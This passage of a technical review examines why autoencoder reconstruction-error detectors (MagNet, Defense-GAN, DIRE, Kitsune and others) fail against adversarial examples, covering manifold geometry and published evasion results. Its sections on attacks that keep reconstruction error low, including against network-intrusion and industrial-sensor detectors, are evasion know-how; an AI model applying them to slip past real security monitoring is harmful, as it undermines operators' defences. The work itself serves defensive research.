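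### Why such a small change still fools the classifier

The detector and the classifier respond to different properties of a perturbation. The L2 error gives every pixel equal weight, so if the autoencoder reproduces none of the perturbation, only the perturbation's length matters. The classifier responds strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in most others, and the attacker uses gradients to find the directions that produce a strong response.

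The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples shows the size of the mismatch. Suppose that each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and that a clean image is on the correct side of the decision boundary by a score of 0.5. An attacker who moves every value in the direction that lowers the score needs a change of only

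0.5 / (0.05 · 3,072) = 0.0033

per value, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. The whole perturbation has a length of 0.18. With a clean error of 1.25, it raises the error by at most about 1% if it is unrelated to the clean residual.

A random perturbation of the same length would raise the error by the same amount, but would typically change the score by only 0.009. The attacker's perturbation changes the score about 55 times as much, a factor of √3,072. Reconstruction error therefore cannot be used to distinguish small, harmless noise from a perturbation that changes the class.

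Liu, Yi and colleagues measured a similar contrast in a real classifier by perturbing 1,000 MNIST digits and recording how far the classifier's high-level features moved. Gaussian noise of intensity 0.3 moved them by 36 on average. At the same nominal intensity, FGSM moved them by 103 and PGD by 96. The ratio is much smaller than in the linear example, partly because the measurement includes feature movement that does not affect the predicted class.

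Shamir and colleagues offer an explanation for why classifiers are so sensitive. Training uses only images on or near the manifold, so it doesn't constrain the classifier's behavior elsewhere. They argue that this behavior develops in a way that makes classification easier. Early in training, the decision boundary moves very close to the manifold, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep gradients normal to the manifold keep the dimples shallow, but they also mean that a tiny step off the manifold is enough to cross the boundary. When they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further.

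If this account is right, attacks mostly perturb inputs in directions that a good autoencoder does not reproduce. Nearly all of the perturbation then contributes to the residual, which is the best case for the detector. The detector can still fail, because attackers favor these directions for how steeply the classifier's output changes along them, and that steepness means a small perturbation is enough.

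In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) test their own detector, which reconstructs an image from the classifier's features and measures the L2 error. On MNIST it caught every successful FGSM and PGD image, but between 19% and 63% of untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, depending on the network, fooled the classifier and went undetected. A related reason they give for these misses is that L2 distance is only a proxy for visual similarity, and is less meaningful for colour images with more dimensions. Changing the norm would not remove the mismatch, because no norm on pixel values depends on the classifier.

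## Whether adversarial inputs lie off the manifold at all

A detector based on reconstruction error relies on adversarial inputs lying off the data manifold. Measurements on several image datasets show that ordinary attacks produce inputs that lie off it. But an attacker who searches along the manifold can find misclassified inputs there, and an ideal autoencoder reproduces those inputs perfectly.

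### What MagNet's definition settles

Meng and Chen define adversarial examples as lying off the manifold. Their definition doesn't specify how far off, and a detector needs a distance large enough to measure. Someone can also still submit a misclassified input that lies on the manifold. Suppose they thicken the strokes of an 8 until the classifier labels it a 3. If a person could plausibly have written the new digit, it is a natural input under this definition, and the classifier's mistake is an ordinary test error.

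Meng and Chen give two reasons for leaving out natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers traditionally treat these errors as poor generalisation, and finding them by brute force would mean collecting and labelling huge numbers of images. The second reason does not apply to an attacker who has a model that generates natural-looking images, because the attacker can use gradients to search the model's outputs.

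Meng and Chen also make the empirical claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold "with high probability". Samangouei and colleagues similarly expect adversarial images to be further than clean ones from anything their generator can produce. Whether these expectations hold depends on the direction in which attacks move an image.

### Why attacks would leave the manifold

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a decision boundary can run very close to the data without hurting accuracy. They first reject Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in a classifier's score. A clean image's score grows just as fast with the number of pixels, so the relative size of the change stays the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels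 to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool them on 99% of the digits looked equally strong.

Their own explanation is that a boundary can tilt in directions where the data hardly vary. In one calculation, the data have a variance of 1 along the manifold and one millionth across it. The boundary tilts from 9° to 81° away from perpendicular to the manifold, which makes it almost parallel. Only 0.2% of clean points change class. But for a point one standard deviation from the middle of the data, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16, and 98% of the squared length of the shortest step across the boundary is now perpendicular to the manifold. In their experiments, linear classifiers tilted this way when they had too little regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from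 fitting quirks of its training data.

The dimpled-manifold account of Shamir and colleagues also predicts that adversarial inputs to deep networks lie slightly off the manifold. In this account, vast regions on either side of the manifold contain images that the network classifies as cats or guacamole, although they look like neither, and the shortest way to change an image's class is a small step into one of these regions.

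Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that the loss gradient of a well-trained classifier at a clean image is normal to the manifold. Such a classifier has a low and nearly constant loss on the manifold around the image, and if moving along the manifold does not change the loss, the gradient has no component in any tangent direction. The argument assumes that the classifier makes no errors on the manifold nearby, so it cannot rule out adversarial examples there.

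### Measuring the direction of ordinary attacks

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, to test whether attacks leave it. The dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Six numbers describe these transformations, so the images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space.

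They attacked classifiers using PGD with ε = 0.3, stopping as soon as the predicted class changed. For each of 4,377 adversarial images, they then searched over the six numbers for the nearest clean image, which was almost always the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, as it would be for a purely normal step. (The search kept the typeface fixed, so another typeface could sometimes have offered a nearer image.)

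On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat subspace spanned by 50 neighbouring images. The 3,837 adversarial images also left this subspace at nearly a right angle. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave similar results on both datasets.

Shamir and colleagues measured the angle using autoencoders. They slightly changed each number in an image's code, decoded the results, and took the changes in the image as tangent directions. They then measured how much of each PGD perturbation lay along these directions, and also ran attacks restricted to those directions. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The percentages in the table are approximate because they come from average ratios of lengths.

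| Dataset | Tangent directions | Squared length off the manifold, random step | Squared length off the manifold, PGD | Length of on-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 98% | 93% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 96% | 97% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 98% | 97% | 5.7 times |

The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but random steps are too. The perturbations were slightly more perpendicular than random steps on CIFAR-10, slightly less so on ImageNet and clearly less so on MNIST. On FONTS, where the manifold has six dimensions, over 99% of a random step's squared length would also be perpendicular to it. The on-manifold attacks were longer by about as much as we would expect from the small number of tangent directions. If a classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, an attack restricted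 to the manifold would have to be about 7 times as long as an unrestricted one on MNIST, 4.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 times on ImageNet.

These measurements support the premise that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but they give little support to the stronger idea that classifiers are especially sensitive in directions normal to the manifold. The CIFAR-10 measurement is also rough, because Shamir and colleagues took the tangent directions at each image's reconstruction, which was on average 7.88 away from the image, about 26 times the length of the perturbation.

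*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar departure from the manifold in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. The representations of adversarial images had unusually large components in directions where clean images rarely have large ones. This manifold consists of CLIP's internal representations, so the result does not show how far the images move in pixel space.

The direction of an adversarial perturbation also depends on the classifier under attack. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on adversarial images with their correct labels. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that attacks on these classifiers stay closer to the manifold, and closer still if the training used a stronger attack. Shamir and colleagues also expect this, because in their account adversarial training moves the decision boundary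 further away in directions normal to the manifold but hardly changes the distance along it, so more of the gradient points along the manifold. Making the classifier more robust may therefore force attackers to use larger perturbations, but in directions that an autoencoder is more likely to copy.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues showed in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a very accurate classifier can have adversarial examples on the manifold. Each input in their dataset is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. An attack that only moves the point along its sphere keeps it on the manifold and cannot change the correct answer.

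"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell apart points from two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The paper then attacked it with PGD, starting from random points on the inner sphere and rescaling the input after every step to keep it on that sphere. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

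Errors can be both this rare and this close because almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any given equator. The errors are furthest from a typical point if they form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. From this, Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier, the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere is at most about

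Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ and n is the number of dimensions. For n = 500, the limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, 0.17 at one in 10,000 and 0.23 at one in 10 million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance.

A classifier with no errors would escape this limit, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. It used units that square their input, which suit spheres better than ReLUs, and it trained on a continuous supply of new points. When they trained the same network on only a million points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests. However, its boundary was misplaced along most of the 500 axes, and it had adversarial examples.

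The spheres are very different from image manifolds. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so each point has only one normal direction, and a random step runs almost entirely along the manifold. Around an MNIST digit, by contrast, most directions are normal. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, although some may still have existed. The experiment shows that adversarial examples do not have to leave the manifold, but it is weak evidence about images.

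Later theory also suggests caution about applying the result to images. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proved that if a class takes up enough of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of its points have an adversarial example a short distance away along the sphere. But the proof for image-like inputs assumes an upper limit on how densely each class is concentrated, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains. Other work found that adversarial examples are not inevitable if the classes are concentrated in small enough regions. Data on a thin manifold are highly concentrated, so the proof may not apply to them.

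### Searching the manifold of images

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on image manifolds. On FONTS, they could adjust the true transformations. On EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, they trained a VAE-GAN for each class. This is a variational autoencoder whose training also includes a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real images. The attack has three steps:

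1. Encode a clean image as a short code (ten numbers for the learned manifolds).
2. Change each number by up to 0.3, following the gradient that raises the classifier's loss.
3. Decode the result into a new image.

Each decoder had learned from only one class, so they assumed that its outputs kept the correct label.

The attack found misclassified images on all four datasets, although they were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues measured distances to a manifold approximated from neighbouring images, and by this measure some of the misclassified images were hardly distinguishable from clean test images.

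Training on more images, up to 40,000, reduced both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack, but made little difference to ordinary attacks. On-manifold adversarial examples are therefore closely related to ordinary test errors, as Meng and Chen's definition implies, though an attacker can search for them deliberately.

Strictly speaking, only the FONTS attack with the known transformations shows that adversarial examples exist on a true manifold. The VAE-GANs sometimes produced malformed letters, and most of the adversarial faces were not very realistic.

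Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found adversarial examples among the outputs of the kind of generator that Defense-GAN uses. Defense-GAN replaces an input with the closest image its generator G can produce, then classifies that image. They looked for a code z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where x is a clean MNIST digit, ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and c balances the two aims. The search took 50,000 gradient steps, or less than a minute per digit, and always succeeded. The resulting images were on average 1.46 times as far from the originals as those from an attack on the undefended classifier, or about 2.1 compared with 1.45. Part of this distance is simply the gap between a real digit and the closest image that the generator can produce.

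Staying on the manifold lengthened the perturbation much less here than in the MNIST experiment by Shamir and colleagues, where it made the perturbation 3.6 times as long. The two experiments used different classifiers and models of the manifold, so the increase in length probably depends heavily on both.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites the on-manifold examples of Stutz and colleagues as proof that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples. It instead emphasises the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists the off-manifold account, alongside others such as local linearity and reliance on fragile features.

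Diffusion models can also generate adversarial images that look natural. *NatADiff* (2025) used one to generate images for 12 pairs of classes and plotted a classifier's representations of them in two dimensions. The adversarial images formed clusters between the true class and the attack's target class. Such plots can distort distances, so they do not show whether the images lie on the manifold in pixel space.

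### Why a threshold cannot catch on-manifold inputs

If an autoencoder leaves every point of the data manifold M unchanged, an adversarial input on M has zero reconstruction error, however large the perturbation that produced it. A real autoencoder has some error on such an input, but it also has some on clean inputs. A threshold low enough to reject the adversarial input would therefore also reject clean inputs with equal or greater error.

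If an input lies slightly off the manifold M, its true distance d(x) is above zero, and an autoencoder with smaller and more uniform reconstruction error on clean data could make it detectable. A better autoencoder does not help when the input lies on the manifold, because even a defender who knew M exactly would calculate d(x) = 0.

Reconstruction error depends on a learned manifold, the set of images that the autoencoder reproduces unchanged. This set can include images that are off the true manifold and leave out images that are on it.

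| Position of the adversarial input | True distance | Reconstruction error | Would a better model of M help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both manifolds | 0 | 0 | No |
| On the true manifold only | 0 | Similar to the clean residual | No, the error would fall to 0 |
| On the learned manifold only | Above 0, possibly large | 0 | Yes, if it no longer reproduced the input |
| Slightly off both | Small | Clean residual, slightly changed | Yes, if the clean residual became small and uniform enough |

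The unrecognisable digits that Bouman and Heskes constructed are close to the third case. The malformed letters from the VAE-GANs probably belong there too, relative to the VAE-GANs' own learned manifolds. A detector with a different autoencoder has a different learned manifold, so it might reconstruct the letters with a large error.

A real defence may also fail to reproduce images on its own learned manifold. When Athalye and colleagues gave their generated digits to the actual Defense-GAN, the attack failed. A perfect search would have returned each digit unchanged, but the real search often ended at a different image, which the classifier could then label correctly. They built a second attack that runs the real search but calculates gradients as if the search left the image unchanged. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 55%, using perturbations of length up to about 4.

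They measured whether Defense-GAN classified the images correctly, not whether it would have rejected them for a large reconstruction error. An imperfect search might give some generated digits an error above the threshold, but it does the same to clean digits, so a large error from this cause does not reliably distinguish the two.

For photographs, a learned projection can differ greatly from the true one. Diffusion purification defends a classifier by adding noise to an image and then removing it with a diffusion model, which is meant to bring the image back to the manifold before classification. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the purified images were roughly four to five times as far from the clean originals in L2 distance as the adversarial images had been. If the perturbations were nearly normal to the manifold, as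 measurements of ordinary attacks suggest, a true projection would have brought the images back close to the originals. A reconstruction error calculated from the purified images would therefore mostly measure changes made by the diffusion model, not the attacker's perturbation.

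## Adversarial inputs that keep the error low by design

An adversarial input x succeeds against a detector based on reconstruction error only if the classifier mislabels it and E(x) stays below the threshold. Standard attacks are optimized only for the first condition, and meet the second only when the perturbation happens to add little to the error. Since 2017, researchers have designed attacks that target both conditions, and in most of their tests the detectors missed the majority of adversarial inputs.

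### Changing fewer pixels

Changing how an attack measures the size of its perturbation can help even an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack tends to alter many pixels slightly. In 2018, Lu and colleagues compared it with the elastic-net attack, which minimises a mix of the perturbation's L1 and L2 norms. The L1 term leaves a pixel unchanged unless changing it helps enough to fool the classifier, so the perturbation is concentrated in fewer pixels. They ran both attacks on an undefended classifier, then tested the altered images on the same classifier protected by MagNet.

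On MNIST, about 90% of the images made with the elastic-net attack got past MagNet, compared with 10% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the rates were about 80% and 52%. Because MagNet's MNIST detectors use only the reconstruction error, at least 90% of the digits altered by the elastic-net attack must have had errors below both thresholds.

The attack's success rates of 90% and 80% may be too high for MagNet at its best. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy and could not reproduce MagNet's best results, although one of its designers explained the training procedure to them. Meng and Chen had reported that MagNet stopped over 99% of Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST and over 80% on CIFAR-10 at every confidence setting κ, so the copy was clearly weaker. The rates are also the best from several attack settings, and an oblivious attacker would not know which to use. With the smallest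 L1 part, only 46% to 70% of images got past, even at the best κ.

The same designer suggested ways to strengthen MagNet. Widening the autoencoders helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the elastic-net attack's best success rate rose to 94% on both datasets. Training the autoencoders to minimise the L1 error did not stop the elastic-net attack either. Adding two detectors based on the classifier's outputs to the MNIST version cut the attack's best success rate from 90% to 56%, but also lowered the accuracy on clean digits from 99.1% to 97.8%.

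### When the attacker knows the design

Meng and Chen conceded that MagNet does not withstand a white-box attacker, who can attack MagNet and the classifier together as one larger classifier. They proposed making the defence unpredictable by training many autoencoders and picking one at random for each session or even each input. The choice is kept secret from the attacker, like the key to a cipher.

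One test on CIFAR-10 used eight autoencoders of the same design, trained with a penalty for resembling each other. When the attacker and the defender used the same autoencoder, the classifier's accuracy on the adversarial images was about 0%. When they used different ones, it was between 90% and 94%. When the defender picked one of the eight at random, accuracy was 80% to 82%, about what we would expect if the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight.

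This experiment did not test reconstruction error as a detector. Meng and Chen removed the detectors and kept only the reformer because the standard Carlini-Wagner attack can target only one network's decision. They also set κ to 0, because MagNet relies on its detectors to stop high-confidence images. But low-confidence images are also less likely to transfer, meaning to fool a network other than the one used to make them.

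Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet, including its detectors. In a grey-box attack, they trained their own copies of the autoencoders, looked for images that got past all the copies, and then tried those images on the defender's version. The table gives their results for 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 length, no defence | Mean L2 length, MagNet | Increase |
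|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |

A perturbation of length 0.45, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about two brightness levels out of 255. On MNIST, a perturbation of length 2.25 changes each pixel by about 20 levels, which is easier to see. In the earlier experiment, images made to fool one autoencoder rarely fooled another, but images made to fool many of them nearly always fooled the defender's as well.

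Defense-GAN reconstructs images by searching a generator's outputs. Athalye and colleagues attacked it but did not settle whether the reconstruction errors would have revealed the adversarial images. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) checked this in *Stochastic Substitute Training*. They made adversarial digits using a substitute classifier, trained without any information from Defense-GAN, and tested candidate images on the defended classifier as they went.

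The attack succeeded on all 100 MNIST digits tested, with an average perturbation length of 3.23. The adversarial digits had an average reconstruction error of 0.0157 and a maximum of 0.0431, so all of them were below the detection threshold of 0.0536.

That threshold was lenient. Hashemi and colleagues set it at the largest error of any clean digit that the defended classifier labelled correctly, so it rejected none of those 9,713 digits. Lowering it by almost a fifth would still have caught no adversarial digits. The researchers do not report the distribution of clean errors, so we cannot tell how many clean digits a much stricter threshold would reject.

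### Why both conditions can hold at once

The reconstruction error reduces an image to one number, and many images share any given value. An ordinary autoencoder's error is also differentiable, so an attacker can follow its gradient as they can the classifier's.

A short calculation shows how little the second condition can cost. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin m. Let g be the gradient of that margin and h the gradient of the reconstruction error. For a small perturbation δ, the attacker needs

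g·δ = −m, to reach the decision boundary, and

h·δ = 0, to leave the error unchanged.

Without the second condition, the shortest perturbation has length m/‖g‖. With it, the shortest has length

m / (‖g‖ · sin φ),

where φ is the angle between g and h. If the two gradients are at right angles, the second condition costs nothing. At 60° the perturbation has to be 15% longer, and at 30° twice as long. Two random directions in the 784 dimensions of MNIST are so close to a right angle that the increase is typically less than 0.1%.

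The detector therefore obstructs the attacker only if the changes that fool the classifier are nearly the same as those that raise the error. Training the autoencoder and the classifier separately does nothing to make them similar. A second detector that measures the error in another norm adds one more constraint, which still leaves the attacker 782 of MNIST's 784 input dimensions.

The calculation holds only for small perturbations. With larger ones, the squared length of the part that the autoencoder fails to copy also raises the error. But the error only has to stay below the threshold. In the earlier example, the average clean error was 2.0 and the threshold was 3.16. A perturbation to an image with the average error could have an uncopied part of length up to 2.45 before the detector rejected the image, provided that part was unrelated to the image's existing error.

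An attacker who does not need to stay close to a clean image has even more inputs to choose from. An autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs in some regions far from the data, and Bouman and Heskes warn that evasion attacks can exploit those regions.

Meng and Chen give a more general reason to expect such attacks to succeed. A defended classifier with almost no adversarial examples would have to agree with human judgement on almost every input off the manifold, and they saw no evidence that anyone would soon build one.

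### How much the attacker has to know

Defenders can reply, with some justification, that these attacks assume the attacker knows too much. Lu and colleagues call the assumption behind Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet "much stronger" than the oblivious setting, and in their tests on MNIST, MagNet still stopped 90% of standard Carlini-Wagner images. An attacker who must fool the detector as well as the classifier needs a larger perturbation, and training copies of the defence requires similar data. Carlini and Wagner used the same public datasets as the defender, so their result does not cover a defender who trains on private data.

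Secrecy is a weak reason to rely on the detector. The elastic-net attack got past MagNet without any knowledge of it. A secret autoencoder is also unlike a secret key, because autoencoders trained on the same images learn nearly the same function, whereas a wrong key does not decrypt the message. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone claiming security against a grey-box attacker test the defence with adversarial examples made against a copy of it. Examples made against an undefended classifier are too weak a test.

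For detectors of AI-generated images, secrecy is even less realistic. As Demchenko and colleagues point out, someone who makes an image with a public generator already has the generator's autoencoder, which is the main component of the detector. (Here, the forger has to raise the error, not keep it low.)

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested how much such attackers need to know. They attacked the detectors DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, the last of which Demchenko and colleagues also tested. DIRE reconstructs the image with a diffusion model and trains a classifier on the pixel differences. LaRE² trains a classifier on the errors that a diffusion model makes when it predicts noise added to the image's code. The test images were photographs and images from four generators, and the attack changed no colour value by more than 8/255.

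When the attacker knew everything about the detector, accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all three. When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the training data, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, which is no better than guessing because half of the images were photographs. Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors tended to give every image the same answer, so accuracy near 50% does not mean that half of the forgeries passed. A detector that labels every image "generated" catches every forgery but wrongly flags every photograph.

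They attribute the weakness to the small size of DIRE's residuals. On average, the attack changed the residual by about 90% of its original length. MagNet can miss a small perturbation because the clean residual is already large, whereas DIRE uses the residual itself as evidence, and that residual is small enough for a perturbation to overwrite.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the classifiers in DIRE and LaRE² on adversarial images. DIRE's accuracy under attack stayed between 0% and 3.4%. The attack changed LaRE²'s residuals less, and LaRE² reached 90% accuracy on images from the generator FLUX but only 23% to 39% on images from the other three generators.

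### Network traffic and industrial sensors

In network intrusion detection, an autoencoder trained on normal traffic raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is high. There is usually no separate classifier to fool. The attacker starts with malicious traffic that has a high error and has to lower the error without disabling the attack.

Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, tested Kitsune, which computes over 100 statistics about each packet and its connection. Several small autoencoders reconstruct groups of these statistics, and a final autoencoder combines their errors into one score. Changing as few as 1.38 of the statistics on average fooled Kitsune. The researchers altered the statistics directly, without sending real traffic, but they argue that an attacker who understood how Kitsune computes the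 statistics could produce packets to match.

Industrial control systems provide a more realistic test. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba and Taormina (2019) describe attackers who hide an attack on a physical process by falsifying some of its sensor readings. One version used its own autoencoder to make abnormal readings look normal, and it worked against detectors built from three kinds of neural network. Erba and Taormina also demonstrated the attacks in real time on an industrial testbed.

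Attacks on network packets are more constrained than attacks on images, because an altered packet still has to be valid. Swain, Kumar and colleagues addressed this in *PANDA* by converting packet sequences into images that can be converted back. Their attack changes only the time between packets, so the addresses, ports and packet lengths stay the same.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that this attack largely stopped working once the altered traffic was saved as actual packets. Saving rounds the timestamps to whole microseconds and forces them to run forwards, which undoes much of the perturbation. The reconstruction error then returned almost to its pre-attack value. Testing attacks on a detector's numerical inputs can therefore overstate the danger from real traffic.

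The same paper proposes two more detectors, one of which measures the share of the reconstruction error that falls on the timing data. An attack that changes only the timing shifts this share, even if it brings the total error to an acceptable level. The detector caught 99.7% of altered traffic samples and wrongly flagged 2 of 39,058 unaltered ones. But it caught only 28% and 24% of samples from two types of attack involving one smart light bulb.

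The other detector is a small autoencoder trained only on the timing data. It caught 98.6% of altered samples, but these samples had been saved as packets, so the original detector might have caught many of them anyway. Both detectors use timing because the researchers knew that the attack changes it. The researchers also assumed in their tests that the attacker was unaware of the new detectors, and they acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields, or took these detectors into account, might evade them.

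Attackers can also try to make altered traffic resemble normal variation, as *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) does with a diffusion model. Its attacks lowered the AUC of MANDA, a detector based on a learned manifold, by up to 0.267 compared with standard attacks. MANDA does not use an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the result is only indirect evidence about detectors that do.

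## What is added to cover inputs close to the data

A perturbation too small to noticeably raise the reconstruction error can still change the classifier's prediction. Most detectors that build on this error therefore use the classifier as well as the autoencoder. Detectors based on diffusion models use only the error, but measure it at several noise levels.

### Comparing the classifier's outputs

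MagNet's second kind of detector runs the classifier on both x and its reconstruction r(x) and measures how much the two outputs differ. Meng and Chen had observed that the outputs can differ significantly even when the reconstruction error is small.

The classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, l₁, l₂ and so on, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T).

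T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Let P be the list of probabilities for x, Q the list for r(x), and A the average of the two lists. The detector rejects x if the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q exceeds a threshold:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ · D(P‖A) + ½ · D(Q‖A), where D(P‖A) = Σᵢ Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ/Aᵢ).

D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With natural logarithms, the JSD runs from 0 for identical outputs to 0.69 for outputs that assign all probability to different classes.

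An invented example shows how sensitive this is. Suppose a linear classifier has two classes, and its margin is the first logit minus the second. Each of an image's 3,072 pixel values affects the margin with a weight of +0.2 or −0.2. A clean image has a margin of +2, so the classifier gives the first class a probability of 88%. An attacker changes every pixel value by 0.0065, less than two brightness levels out of 255, in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin falls by 0.0065 · 0.2 · 3,072 ≈ 4, to −2, and the probability falls to 12%. Suppose also that the autoencoder removes the perturbation, and its reconstruction has a margin of +1.8 for both the clean and the altered image.

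The perturbation has a length of 0.36. If the clean reconstruction error is 1.25, it rises by 4% to 1.30. The divergence rises more than 500-fold, from 0.0006 to 0.31.

The temperature matters when the classifier is very confident. The table also includes a confident clean image and a strong attack that the autoencoder weakens but does not undo.

| Image | Margin of x | Margin of r(x) | Divergence at T = 1 | Divergence at T = 10 |
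|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, low confidence | 2 | 1.8 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 |
| Clean, high confidence | 20 | 14 | under 0.00001 | 0.0058 |
| Slight attack | −2 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.0045 |
| Strong attack | −20 | −8 | 0.0001 | 0.028 |

At T = 1, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of almost 1 both before and after reconstruction, so the strong attack has a lower divergence than one of the clean images. Dividing the logits by 10 makes the strong attack detectable, but the slight attack then has a lower divergence than the confident clean image. Meng and Chen found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where low temperatures worked better against low-confidence attacks and high temperatures worked better against high-confidence ones. They used two of these detectors on that dataset, at T = 10 and T = 40, and let each reject at most 1% of clean validation images.

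The divergence is large only if reconstruction changes the classifier's output. P and Q are nearly the same if the autoencoder copies the perturbation, or if the adversarial input lies on the manifold and the autoencoder reproduces it. Meng and Chen tested these detectors only against oblivious attackers. The clearest evidence that the detectors help comes from Lu and colleagues, whose elastic-net attack succeeded less often after they added two of the detectors to MagNet's MNIST version. Carlini and Wagner's grey-box attack still got past MagNet on CIFAR-10.

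### Removing the perturbation instead of detecting it

MagNet's reformer passes every input that the detectors accept through an autoencoder, and the classifier receives only the reconstruction. If this removes enough of the perturbation, the classifier labels the input correctly even though the detectors did not detect the attack.

Attacks that stop just past the decision boundary are the easiest to undo. Suppose that a clean image has a margin of m in favour of the correct class, and that the attack gives the wrong class a lead of κ. If the classifier is roughly linear over this distance, the reformer has to remove a share of the perturbation's effect greater than

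κ / (m + κ).

For m = 2, this share is 5% when κ is 0.1, 50% when κ is 2, and 91% when κ is 20.

Meng and Chen tested the whole defence on ten attacks. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, where the classifier's accuracy on clean images is 90.6% without MagNet. Their figures count both rejected images and images classified correctly after reforming, so they are not detection rates.

| Attack | Norm | Size limit | Correct without MagNet | Correct with MagNet |
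|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.05 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative gradient | L∞ | 0.01 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative gradient | L∞ | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative gradient | L2 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative gradient | L2 | 0.5 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | L∞ | none | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | none | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | none | 0.0% | 83.0% |
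| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | none | 0.0% | 77.5% |

In all three pairs of attacks that differ only in perturbation size, MagNet did worse on the smaller perturbation, though sometimes only slightly. The gap is largest for the iterative L2 attack, with 76.3% for the smaller perturbation and 83.3% for the larger. Larger perturbations are harder for the reformer to undo, so the better results on them probably come from the detectors.

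MagNet also did much better against the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack than against the iterative L2 attack with a limit of 0.25. This is likely because the iterative attack keeps increasing the classifier's error until it runs out of steps. Its images can end up well past the decision boundary while staying very close to the originals, which makes them hard to reform and detect.

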